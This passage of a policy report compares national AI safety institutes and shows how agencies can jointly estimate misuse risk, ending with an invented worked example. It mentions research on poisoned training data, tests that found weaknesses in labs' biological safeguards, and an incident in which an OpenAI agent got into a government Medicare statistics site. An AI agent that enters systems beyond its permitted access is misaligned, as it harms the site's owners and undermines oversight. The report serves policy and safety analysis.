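The government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership between government, universities and industry, in November 2024, three months before it renamed the institute. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*, LASR's members include the universities of Oxford and Belfast, the innovation company Plexal, the Foreign Office, DSIT and the intelligence agencies. The Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is also a member.

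LASR's mission is to reduce risks "to and from AI". Risks to AI include someone planting corrupted examples in a model's training data or stealing the finished model. The UK institute concentrates more on risks from AI, such as a model that helps an attacker, but the two subjects sometimes overlap. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a large study of corrupted training data by the institute and Anthropic, which found that even tiny corruptions can have effects that last through training. That study would have suited LASR equally well. DSIT belongs to LASR and also houses the institute, so its officials should at least be able to prevent the two from duplicating each other's work.

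Beaumont also gives the best account of work that has actually happened. In 2025, he writes, the institute held several exercises and briefings, some of them with national security bodies, to help officials prepare for new AI capabilities and work together faster in a crisis. He doesn't name the partners or the scenarios. Exercises are a good way to combine knowledge that people can't simply write down for one another. AI specialists can describe a model that might exist in a year, and agency officials can work through what they would do about it. Each side learns what the other had failed to consider, without anyone having to hand over secret files.

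### The criminal misuse team

The Home Office link is the most concrete of those Kyle announced, because it came with a dedicated team and an initial research topic. The team is based in the institute and works with the Home Office to research crimes that AI could make easier. Early on, it was to explore ways of preventing abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for making such images.

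An AI laboratory can't get far alone in this field. Making an image of this kind is generally a crime in the UK even if software generates it, so a tester can't simply ask a model for one. Researchers need a lawful substitute for that test, and they need to know how offenders behave, which police and the Home Office know much better than AI scientists do. The Home Office also needs technical advice to define the tools it wants to ban. The definition has to exclude ordinary image generators but be wide enough that offenders can't get round it with a small change to the model.

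Fraud is common and mostly not secret, so the Home Office can contribute large numbers of cases, whereas Dstl or GCHQ might contribute a few closely guarded facts. Researchers can then check whether the help a model gives a fraudster in a test matches how criminals use it.

DSIT reports its measures against AI-generated abuse material as part of its online safety policy, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the team contributed to them.

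### Health and biosecurity

Kyle's announcements put biological weapons near the top of the institute's concerns, but neither names a health body. The UK Health Security Agency has an obvious interest because it watches for outbreaks of infectious disease and prepares the response. So does the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the national biological security strategy that the government published in 2023.

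The health agency can tell the institute how soon a hospital laboratory would notice an unusual infection, and whether the country has a vaccine or drug against it. Cabinet Office officials can see whether several departments have each assumed that another is dealing with the problem. Some cooperation may fall under the term "national security community", which is vague enough to include biosecurity officials, but the announcements contain no commitments on health.

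The biosecurity work that Beaumont describes was with companies. In 2025 the institute tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards and found dozens of weaknesses. Such tests show whether someone can get a dangerous answer out of a model, but not what would happen if they acted on it.

The government has since put far more money into that later question. Healey's October package contains £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million goes to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65 million goes to better surveillance and to medical countermeasures for the most worrying pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for their models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, are partners.

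The Treasury's description of the lab does not mention the institute, which has a separate entry in the same list. The institute assesses whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak, while the lab will investigate whether AI can detect one early. Each needs the other's findings, because faster detection would lower the expected harm from a model that reveals dangerous information, and the institute could tell the lab which pathogens a model is most likely to help with. If nobody is responsible for passing this information between them, the institute may judge biological risk using outdated assumptions about the country's defences.

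### Who holds the senior posts

In mid-2026 the institute's leaders had unusually direct links to the rest of the state. Beaumont, the interim director, had come from GCHQ. Jade Leung was both chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Hogarth was still chair, and the advisory board included people from national security and machine learning, among them Yoshua Bengio.

By late November several of these posts had changed hands. The AI Security Institute named Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as its directors when it published the letter to Burnham. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. Leung gave up both her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside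 a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office did not name a successor to her as technology chief, and promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

The AI Taskforce that Leung now advises is separate from the 2023 taskforce. It belongs to the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Ollie Ilott leads it as a director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott was an early director of the institute, so he knows how much its tests can show.

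People like these are useful mainly because they know whom to contact. A director from GCHQ knows which of his former colleagues works on a given problem and how to phrase a question they are allowed to answer. A technology chief who also advises the prime minister can report a worrying test result the same afternoon, without going through a ministry. But these links end when the person leaves, and in 2026 the institute lost both arrangements within a few months.

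Burnham has since created more formal routes. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also asked the institute to publish its letter and gave it a role in his plans for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Before the G20 meeting in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation of their models.

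This is a lot to ask of just over a hundred technical staff, who also have to run the tests that make the advice valuable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, but they warn against overstretching these staff.

### The argument over the new name

Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities its staff had always had. Hogarth agreed that the focus had been on security from the start, but Beaumont wrote at the end of 2025 that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

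The institute's later work mostly supports what Kyle said. In mid-2026 it was still studying whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control them if they don't, and how AI might manipulate its users. These topics go beyond weapons and crime. Kyle had mentioned that the models themselves might be dangerous, and the letter to Burnham was largely about this risk.

He did rule out bias and freedom of speech, telling Parliament that other parts of his department dealt with them. He gave the example of the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of tackling bias and discrimination. But the institute is the part of the department with agreements to test models before release, so if a new model treats some groups unfairly, officials elsewhere may not find out until the public is using it.

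The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large AI companies, objected instead to the use of frontier AI in defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in this way. She argued that such use is itself a danger to national security, because hackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and adversaries can extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to the systems being declared safe before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

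Khlaaf's reading of the Dstl partnership goes further than the government's words, which concern the risks of frontier AI and not its purchase by the armed forces. But they do not rule out her reading. Biden had barred the American institute from evaluating AI that the US government was considering for its own national security work, and Kyle set no such limit for the UK institute. Checking whether a model could help an attacker and checking whether it is fit for national security work require different tests. A model that reliably refuses to help a terrorist may still make serious mistakes when it summarises intelligence, or leak secret documents it was trained on. Khlaaf would be right if defence officials treated a good result on the first kind of test as approval to use a model for national security work.

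Kyle did not mention AI Now in his statement to Parliament ten days later, and his general case for the change addressed only part of the criticism. He promised to scrutinise all models, wherever they came from, but also described partnerships with the leading companies as a foundation of the institute's work. The press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Another unit in the ministry made that agreement, but the ministry was now both promoting Anthropic's products and testing its models.

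Working with companies, including Anthropic, has not stopped the institute from finding many faults in their products. But it has more to lose from a dispute with a company than a regulator would. No British minister can provide the insulation Khlaaf asked for as long as companies lend their models voluntarily.

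## What designs have other countries used?

Few governments can spend as much on an institute as Britain does, and none of the other institutes can call on weapons laboratories like the American ones, so these institutes have had to choose what to do themselves and what to get from others. Their designs differ mainly in who hosts the institute, whether it employs its own testers, what formal ties it has with defence, health and intelligence agencies, and what it can legally compel others to do.

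Canada and Australia are the most useful comparisons with the UK and the US. All four belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, along with New Zealand, so their security agencies see much of the same secret material. How much of it reaches the Canadian and Australian AI institutes is less clear.

### Canada

Canada built its institute around academic research. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the UK institute's yearly budget. The federal industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, hosts the institute. The ministry's *Question Period Note* (2025), which prepared the minister for questions in Parliament, describes an office in the ministry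 that coordinates policy and deals with other countries. Researchers outside that office do most of the scientific work, in two streams.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which also helps run the national AI strategy, manages the first stream. It received C$27 million for this, as CIFAR announced. Academics propose the projects, and a research council steers the programme, with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). The first ten grants, in June 2025, funded work on subjects such as misinformation and trustworthy models. Two larger projects followed in November, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on models that handle some dialects badly.

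In the second stream, the government chooses the subjects and its own research organisation, the National Research Council, does the work. By late 2025 this stream had 13 projects, including work on deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models.

The projects listed in the ministry's note cover reasonable subjects, but none is about weapons. Canada has agencies that could help with such a project, but the note gives none of them a role in the institute. The Communications Security Establishment collects signals intelligence and runs the national cyber security centre. Defence Research and Development Canada studies protection against chemical and biological weapons, and the Public Health Agency of Canada runs a laboratory in Winnipeg that handles the most dangerous viruses. A short briefing could omit an informal or secret arrangement, but the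 minister would probably have mentioned a formal partnership with the country's main cyber agency.

A senior official told The Logic that, at the launch, the government had not decided which risks the institute would test for or whether it would try to test models before release. The institute has since signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and taken part in tests with institutes abroad.

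*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in June 2026, gives the Canadian institute another C$50 million to track risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of models. Openness suits an institute that relies on academics, but it would be hard to maintain in a test based on classified knowledge about nerve agents. A separate action in the strategy covers cooperation with the police and the security and intelligence agencies on using Canadian AI against fraud and cyberattacks. Another promises work with frontier AI companies to protect the country from national security threats, but doesn't name a body to lead it. Either the institute or the signals intelligence agency could take on that work.

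Canada's AI strategy proposes no new regulation beyond the privacy and online harms bills that the government had long planned to introduce, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. The country's AI safety institute therefore has to rely on companies' consent.

Canada's best published route to sensitive information is through Britain. In July 2025 the Canadian institute put C$1 million into the UK institute's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (Government of Canada, 2025). On 13 October 2026 the two governments agreed to share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew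 Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

Five Eyes channels mostly connect intelligence agencies with one another, so Canada still needs a link between its own agencies and its AI safety institute, even if the information comes from Britain. A British warning about an unreleased model might arrive at the Communications Security Establishment, for example, and someone there would have to know that the institute needed it and have a cleared contact on its staff.

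### Australia

Australia started a year later and gave its institute its own testers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs released under freedom of information law, describes the institute as a branch within the department's technology policy division. The institute has A$29.8 million over the four financial years from 2025–26, or about A$7.5 million a year, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The department planned to have in-house testing of frontier models working by 30 April 2026.

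The branch has four teams. One watches for emerging risks and another evaluates models. A third advises agencies and regulators, and handles relations with the National Intelligence Community, the group of agencies that covers foreign and domestic intelligence. The fourth receives requests from the rest of government, passes them to the right people, and tracks whether the responsible agencies have acted on the risks reported to them. This tracking is a sensible task for a small institute because it takes few staff.

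Australia's AI Safety Institute names two technical partners in government, the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency. The Directorate collects foreign signals intelligence and defends the country's networks, so it knows about both attackers and attacks. CSIRO runs a high-containment laboratory for animal diseases near Melbourne and could presumably help with biological risk, although the institute does not describe any such work. The institute does not name the Australian Centre for Disease Control or the defence department's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group, as partners.

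The government may not have published everything about these relationships. The department blacked out several passages of the briefs under the national security exemption, including one beside the paragraph on recruitment. The remaining text shows that Australia gave a named team the job of talking to the intelligence agencies, which is more than Canada has published. A different team tests models, so a tester with a question about an attack method may have to send it through a colleague, who must understand it well enough to put it to an intelligence officer.

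Australia's wider policy kept civilian AI work separate from security work. Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) is "distinct from" the defence, intelligence and police agencies' arrangements for their own AI. The plan's chapter on safety leaves the most serious security risks to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*). This division avoids disputes over responsibilities, but it also means that the officials who understand frontier models best are not in charge of dealing with the most serious potential misuse.

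The powers of Australia's AI Safety Institute were unclear at first. In November 2025 the government suggested that the institute would make sure AI companies complied with Australian law, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. By February 2026 the department was telling its ministers that the institute was not an enforcement body and had no statutory powers. It works with frontier developers under memoranda of understanding. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, called it "a national testing capability" in July. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, welcomed the government's change of tone but wanted more ambition.

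An incident on 18 June 2026 had already tested the arrangement. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only in September. The prime minister's department then ran a rapid review with several other bodies, including the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

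OpenAI had first reported the breach to Services Australia, whose site was breached. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking but none designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. Because officials were unsure whether it was new, they did not consider the wider consequences early enough. The review called for faster information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the response to major cyber incidents. Abigail Bradshaw, the head of the Signals Directorate, had said on 14 September that Australia had an early warning system for cyber threats but no formal one for AI (Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026)).

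The institute's design can't fairly be blamed for all of this, since no government could have acted in June on a breach that the developer reported in September. But the review suggests that a liaison team was not enough. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the review called for the institute to work more closely with the cyber agencies.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November and announced a regulator for AI safety. To operate in Australia, frontier companies would have to meet legislated standards on security and risk management and report incidents quickly, or face fines, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). They would also have to let outside experts test their systems. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the institute would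 do the independent testing in Australia.

If Parliament passes such a law and gives the institute this role, Australian testers will no longer depend on goodwill. Separating the testers from the regulator might also preserve some of the trust that makes developers talk frankly, although a company will be more careful with a tester whose findings could lead to a fine. The budget in the February brief was for an institute that analysed and advised. Testing for a regulator, on its timetable and to a standard that would survive a legal challenge, is likely to cost considerably more.

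### France

France created no new legal body when it announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, the central security coordinator under the prime minister, steers the institute together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

The four founding members were existing organisations: ANSSI, the national cyber security agency; Inria, the national computer science institute; the national metrology and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a group of data scientists who help French regulators investigate digital platforms. Together they know how to attack computer systems, study models, run reproducible tests and question technology companies.

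The General Secretariat also oversees France's rules on classified information and includes ANSSI. The institute should therefore find cleared staff and secure rooms much more easily than a science ministry would. It is linked to the security agencies through the top of government, so it doesn't depend on personal contacts.

France separates cyber defence from espionage, so ANSSI is not an intelligence agency. Britain and Australia each keep both functions under a signals intelligence agency. The French institute's founding members include no intelligence or health agency. The General Secretariat can ask other parts of the state for help, but experts on epidemics have no guaranteed place in the institute.

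The main drawback of this design is that the institute's work competes with everything else its members do. If a new model needs testing in the week that ANSSI is dealing with an attack on hospitals, the hospitals will probably come first. It is also harder in a network to build a team that tests frontier models full-time and gets better with practice.

### Japan

Japan has a small central institute with many partners. It is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry oversees, and started with a few dozen staff. Its founding partners in government included the National Security Secretariat, the National Police Agency, the defence ministry and the national cyber security centre, as well as the ministries for science, communications and foreign affairs. Public research organisations such as RIKEN, which does basic science, also supply expertise.

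On paper, Japan's institute has one of the broadest security links of any institute. It can take questions about criminals to the police and questions about foreign armies to the defence ministry without a new agreement each time. But the health ministry was not on the founding list, so Japan began with the same gap on outbreaks as the American taskforce.

The government has published little about what the security partners contribute. A hub with few staff can also spend most of its time coordinating. The cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 called for a stronger institute, which would help.

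Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties for developers and gives the AI Safety Institute no power over them. The institute has mostly worked through voluntary guides for companies on evaluation and red-teaming. Its many partners also help, because a guide that a dozen public bodies have already discussed is less likely to contradict their rules.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea and Singapore both placed their institutes in research organisations, which can hire scientists more easily than a ministry can. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory that is among the country's leading centres for computing research. The institute has its own researchers, who evaluate models and study safety methods, and it works with a consortium of companies and universities.

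ETRI also has an affiliated institute that does security research for the state, including work on encryption. Sharing a parent organisation makes contact between that institute and the Korean AI safety institute easier, but it is not a formal link. The AI safety institute's basic design includes no role for the intelligence service or the health authorities.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. It provides for a safety institute by name, which protects the institute from being renamed or dropped by announcement alone. The act also requires developers of the largest models to manage risks throughout a model's life. The science ministry enforces these duties, with a grace period before fines, and the institute provides technical support. The act excludes AI used only for defence or national security, so it gives the institute no role in military work.

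In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had S$50 million in funding from the country's media and technology regulator and its national research fund. Its researchers work on testing, the safe design and use of models, and checking that AI-generated content is what it appears to be. The regulator works closely with the centre and handles much of the contact with industry.

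Singapore's centre is based at a university, which can publish freely, employ foreign scientists and cooperate with almost anyone. However, a university is a poor place for secrets because it has few cleared staff and many visitors. No defence, intelligence or health agency hosts or funds the centre. Singapore does have expertise in its capable Cyber Security Agency, which issues its own guidance on securing AI. Officials in a small, centralised state may coordinate well enough through informal contact, but outsiders can't check whether that contact takes place.

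### India and China

India and China both built networks from existing institutions. In January 2025 India announced a hub-and-spoke institute. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry, and the spokes are universities and research institutions that take on particular projects. Early projects included detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and testing whether AI systems withstand attack.

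This design suits a large country with many languages, strong engineering schools in many cities and a modest budget for a central laboratory. A university in Chennai can work on Tamil-language models without anyone moving to Delhi. The national cyber response agency, CERT-In, belongs to the same ministry as the hub, so the institute has a natural partner for handling incidents. But the basic design does not specify a role for defence scientists or health agencies, and spreading secret work across a dozen campuses would be hard. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 treat the institute as a technical adviser and leave enforcement to existing regulators.

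China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association represents Chinese AI safety work to foreigners, who previously had no obvious organisation to contact. Its members evaluate models and do research under their own names.

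The association has no regulatory powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many generative AI services to the public. China therefore has stronger control over releases than the UK or the US, but a different body from the regulator meets foreign institutes. The association has not published a formal link to the armed forces, the intelligence services or the health authorities. Unannounced links could exist, and foreign partners are likely to assume that they do, which limits what they will share.

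### The European Union

The EU AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the bodies in the international network. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

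A company can't end an evaluation by the EU AI Office by withdrawing, as it could with the British or Canadian institute. The office has its own technical staff and can call on a scientific panel of independent experts, who may alert it to a dangerous model. In 2025 the European Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including the modelling of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

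The EU AI Office's weakness is almost the reverse of France's. The EU has broad civilian expertise, including a cyber security agency, a centre for disease control and a Commission department for health emergencies, but it has no signals intelligence agency or weapons laboratories. Its treaties leave national security solely to each member state, and the AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The office therefore depends on 27 governments for secret intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon, and those governments do not all trust one another with the same information.

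Legal power over developers doesn't remove this problem. If the office needed help judging a model's answer about a pathogen, it could ask the French institute, which is led by a security coordinator, but France would decide how much to share.

### The international network

Small institutes can partly make up for what they lack at home by working together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India and China were not members.

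The network runs joint tests, in which several institutes test the same models in the same way and compare results. In one series, led by Singapore and the UK, members tested models in different languages, and Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. This is a good use of a network because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and no single institute employs speakers of every language. Other exercises examined whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or help with cyberattacks. By taking part, a country with only a few testers learns how larger institutes set up such tests and whether its own results are unusual.

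Members also divide up research. Canada and Australia lead the work on AI-generated content and published an agenda for it in July 2025. Neither country would have had much reason to build a complete programme of its own.

The network is much less useful for sharing secrets. Its members range from close allies of the US to countries with no intelligence agreement with it, so they can share only what all of them are allowed to see. Pairs of countries cooperate on more sensitive work separately. Besides the Canadian agreement, the UK signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026 to bring their two institutes closer, according to GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* (2026). An institute that relies on British evaluations is also affected by Britain's problems. When the British testers lost early access to American models in September 2026, their partners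 had no new British evaluations to use.

That month Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was talking to his counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). Such a body could pool money and testers, but each country's agencies would still have to decide what to tell it.

### The designs side by side

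The column on formal links covers published arrangements only.

| Body | Host | Own technical staff | Formal links to defence, intelligence and health agencies | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal industry ministry | Small office; CIFAR and the National Research Council run the research | No agency named in the ministry's 2025 account; agreement with the UK refers to Five Eyes channels | None |
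| Australia | Industry and science department | Yes, with a dedicated evaluation team | Signals Directorate is a technical partner; one team handles the intelligence agencies; no defence science or public health body named | None; a separate regulator is planned |
| France (INESIA) | No separate body; the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it | Supplied by the four members | Security secretariat and cyber agency; no spy or health agency among the founding members | None of its own |
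| Japan | IT promotion agency under the economy ministry | Yes, but few | Security secretariat, police, defence ministry and cyber centre; health ministry not a founding partner | None |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | Yes | None in its basic design; ETRI has a separate security research affiliate | None; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Yes, university researchers | None among its host and funders | None |
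| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Mostly at universities and research institutions | None in its basic design; the cyber response agency has the same parent ministry | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Yes, plus an expert panel and contractors | No EU intelligence agency or weapons laboratory exists; relies on member states | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models; the Commission can impose fines |
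| China | Association of existing institutions | Supplied by the members | None published | None; other state bodies control releases |

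## How do agencies build a shared threat model?

An AI safety institute and the agencies it works with need to agree on which threats worry them before anyone can test for those threats, and they set out that agreement in a threat model. Governments publish little about how their agencies do this together. However, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers from the US institute, describes steps that agencies can largely follow too.

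### From a harm to a test

The agencies begin by naming one specific harm. "Biological misuse" is too broad, because an epidemic and a poisoned letter require different skills and defences. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, and leaves anthrax and state weapons programmes to separate analyses.

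Then the agencies describe the actors and their resources. Righetti, for example, considers a group of one to five people with up to a million dollars, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. A different group needs its own threat model even if it uses the same AI model. NIST gives the example of automated tools for finding software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a foreign state might use in different ways. The threat also depends on what the actors can already do, since a novice may gain a lot from a clear explanation of standard methods that would add little to a state laboratory's knowledge.

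The next task is to break the route to the harm into stages. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) lists seven, from forming the intention to attack, through design and testing, to release. It concludes that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of the seven easier, though this is a subjective judgement.

A list of stages becomes useful once it shows where people now fail. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single obstacle stops every attempt, and that removing one would not guarantee success. He identifies three difficult tasks: finding a suitable virus, preparing an attack without attracting attention, and doing the laboratory work. AI might help more with some of these than others. NIST points out that models usually help with only some of the tasks in a chain, and that controls on physical materials may matter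 much more than anything a model can explain.

Agencies then have to turn each suspected effect of AI into a question that a test can answer. For example, a test could answer "How many more science graduates finish a harmless stand-in task within eight weeks if they have the model?", but "Could AI help with laboratory work?" is too vague. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much the model changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability or concealment, or the expertise it requires.

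Finally, the agencies decide which result should trigger action and what that action will be, such as asking for stronger safeguards or a release to vetted users only. It is best to decide this before the test, because a developer with a launch date can find reasons to dismiss a bad score. Righetti's trigger for laboratory skills is a controlled trial in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a given difficulty.

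Companies' own thresholds are usually less exact. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that companies set them ad hoc and often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's thresholds for containing no probabilities.

### The formula and who supplies the numbers

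A simple formula combines the estimates:

**Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success**

Expected harm is a long-run average. Ten expected deaths a year could mean one attack in a century that kills a thousand people. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm separately for each route, with and without AI, and add up the differences to get the extra harm from AI. They also adjust for how the developer releases the model. The estimate is lower if only trusted users have access than if the public can reach the model through the company's servers. It may be higher still for an open-weight model, because people can copy it and remove its safeguards.

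No single agency can supply all of these numbers. Intelligence agencies and police know most about attempts, and the public record can be badly wrong. Righetti counts about eight public incidents with the poison ricin in the US this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Police may stop a plot early and not publicise it. Righetti thinks that outside researchers will find it hard to narrow this estimate, but that agencies with private information have more options.

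Defence laboratories can estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed without AI, because they know where even skilled people fail. The institute then estimates how much a particular model changes that likelihood.

Health agencies know most about damage. They can estimate how far a disease would spread before doctors noticed it, whether quarantine would contain it, and how many patients hospitals could treat. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at about 20%, and average deaths in such an epidemic at 2.5 million. He bases the second figure on the history of natural epidemics, in which a few enormous outbreaks account for much of the average. In most of the sources he compares, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Deciding whether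 to include such extreme cases requires expertise that weapons chemists and AI testers don't have.

The damage estimate also goes out of date. A new vaccine or faster disease surveillance lowers the harm that any later attack would do, while cuts to public health laboratories raise it. NIST tells developers to take account of society's preparedness and to revise their estimates when it changes, so a health agency has reason to review its figure even when no new model has come out. Once a dangerous open-weight model has reached the internet, nobody can recall it, and health measures are among the few things a government can still improve. The TRAINS Taskforce had no agency that tracks outbreaks among its founders, so it has to get this estimate from outside unless one has joined since.

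*It's time we took chem out of chem bio* points out that a pathogen multiplies as it spreads, whereas the harm from most chemicals is limited by the amount that someone makes and releases. Health agencies should therefore find it easier to put an upper bound on the damage from a chemical attack. That damage depends heavily on antidotes and on how fast ambulances arrive.

The agencies also need a common scale of probability, so that one agency's "likely" does not mean another's "possible". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the scale used in UK intelligence assessments to the same three factors: attempts, success and severity. It assesses, for instance, that the transfer of capabilities from conflicts between smaller powers is "highly likely" to raise terrorists' success rate but "unlikely" to raise the number of attempts. However, the scale gives only the probability that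 a factor will rise, while the formula requires the size of the rise.

Agencies need to coordinate their estimates because one can depend on another. Righetti notes that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, so an AI model that makes success easier may also increase the number of attempts. Caution also compounds when estimates are multiplied together. If three agencies each double their figure to be safe, the result is eight times too high. The agencies therefore have to agree whether they are giving best guesses or worst cases.

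### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. An intelligence agency expects one serious attempt at a biological attack every two years, or 0.5 a year. Defence scientists divide the attack into four stages and estimate the chances of getting through them at 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%. An attacker has to get through all four, so the overall chance of success is the product of these, 1%. The health agency expects a successful attack to kill 2,000 people. Expected harm without AI is therefore 0.5 × 1% × 2,000, or 10 deaths a year.

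The institute then finds that a new AI model doubles the chance of getting through one of the 20% stages, to 40%. This doubles the overall chance of success to 2% and raises expected deaths to 20 a year, 10 more than without the model. If the model also doubled the chance at the other 20% stage, the overall chance would be 4%. Perfect help with only one of these stages could raise the overall chance to 5% at most, because most attempts would still fail at the other stages.

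The agencies have agreed to act if a model adds 25 or more expected deaths a year. Based on their best guesses, they expect this model to add 10. The table shows how that number changes when one estimate changes and the others stay at their best guess.

| Estimate (all invented) | Who supplies it | Plausible range | Extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Intelligence agencies and police | 0.05 to 5 | 1 to 100 |
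| Increase in the chance of success | Institute, with defence laboratories | 0.5 to 2 percentage points | 5 to 20 |
| Deaths per success | Health agencies | 1,000 to 4,000 | 5 to 20 |

Of the three estimates, only the number of attempts can by itself move the result above the threshold for acting. The institute could spend a year on a larger trial, measure the effect of AI exactly, and still not know whether to act. If the intelligence agency could establish that there is at most one attempt a year, the top figure in the first row would fall from 100 to 20. With the other two estimates at their best guesses, that would be enough to decide whether to act.

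If the model instead encourages more people to try, and attempts double to one a year, expected deaths rise to 1 × 2% × 2,000, or 40 a year, of which the model accounts for 30. That is above the threshold, even though the institute's test results have not changed.

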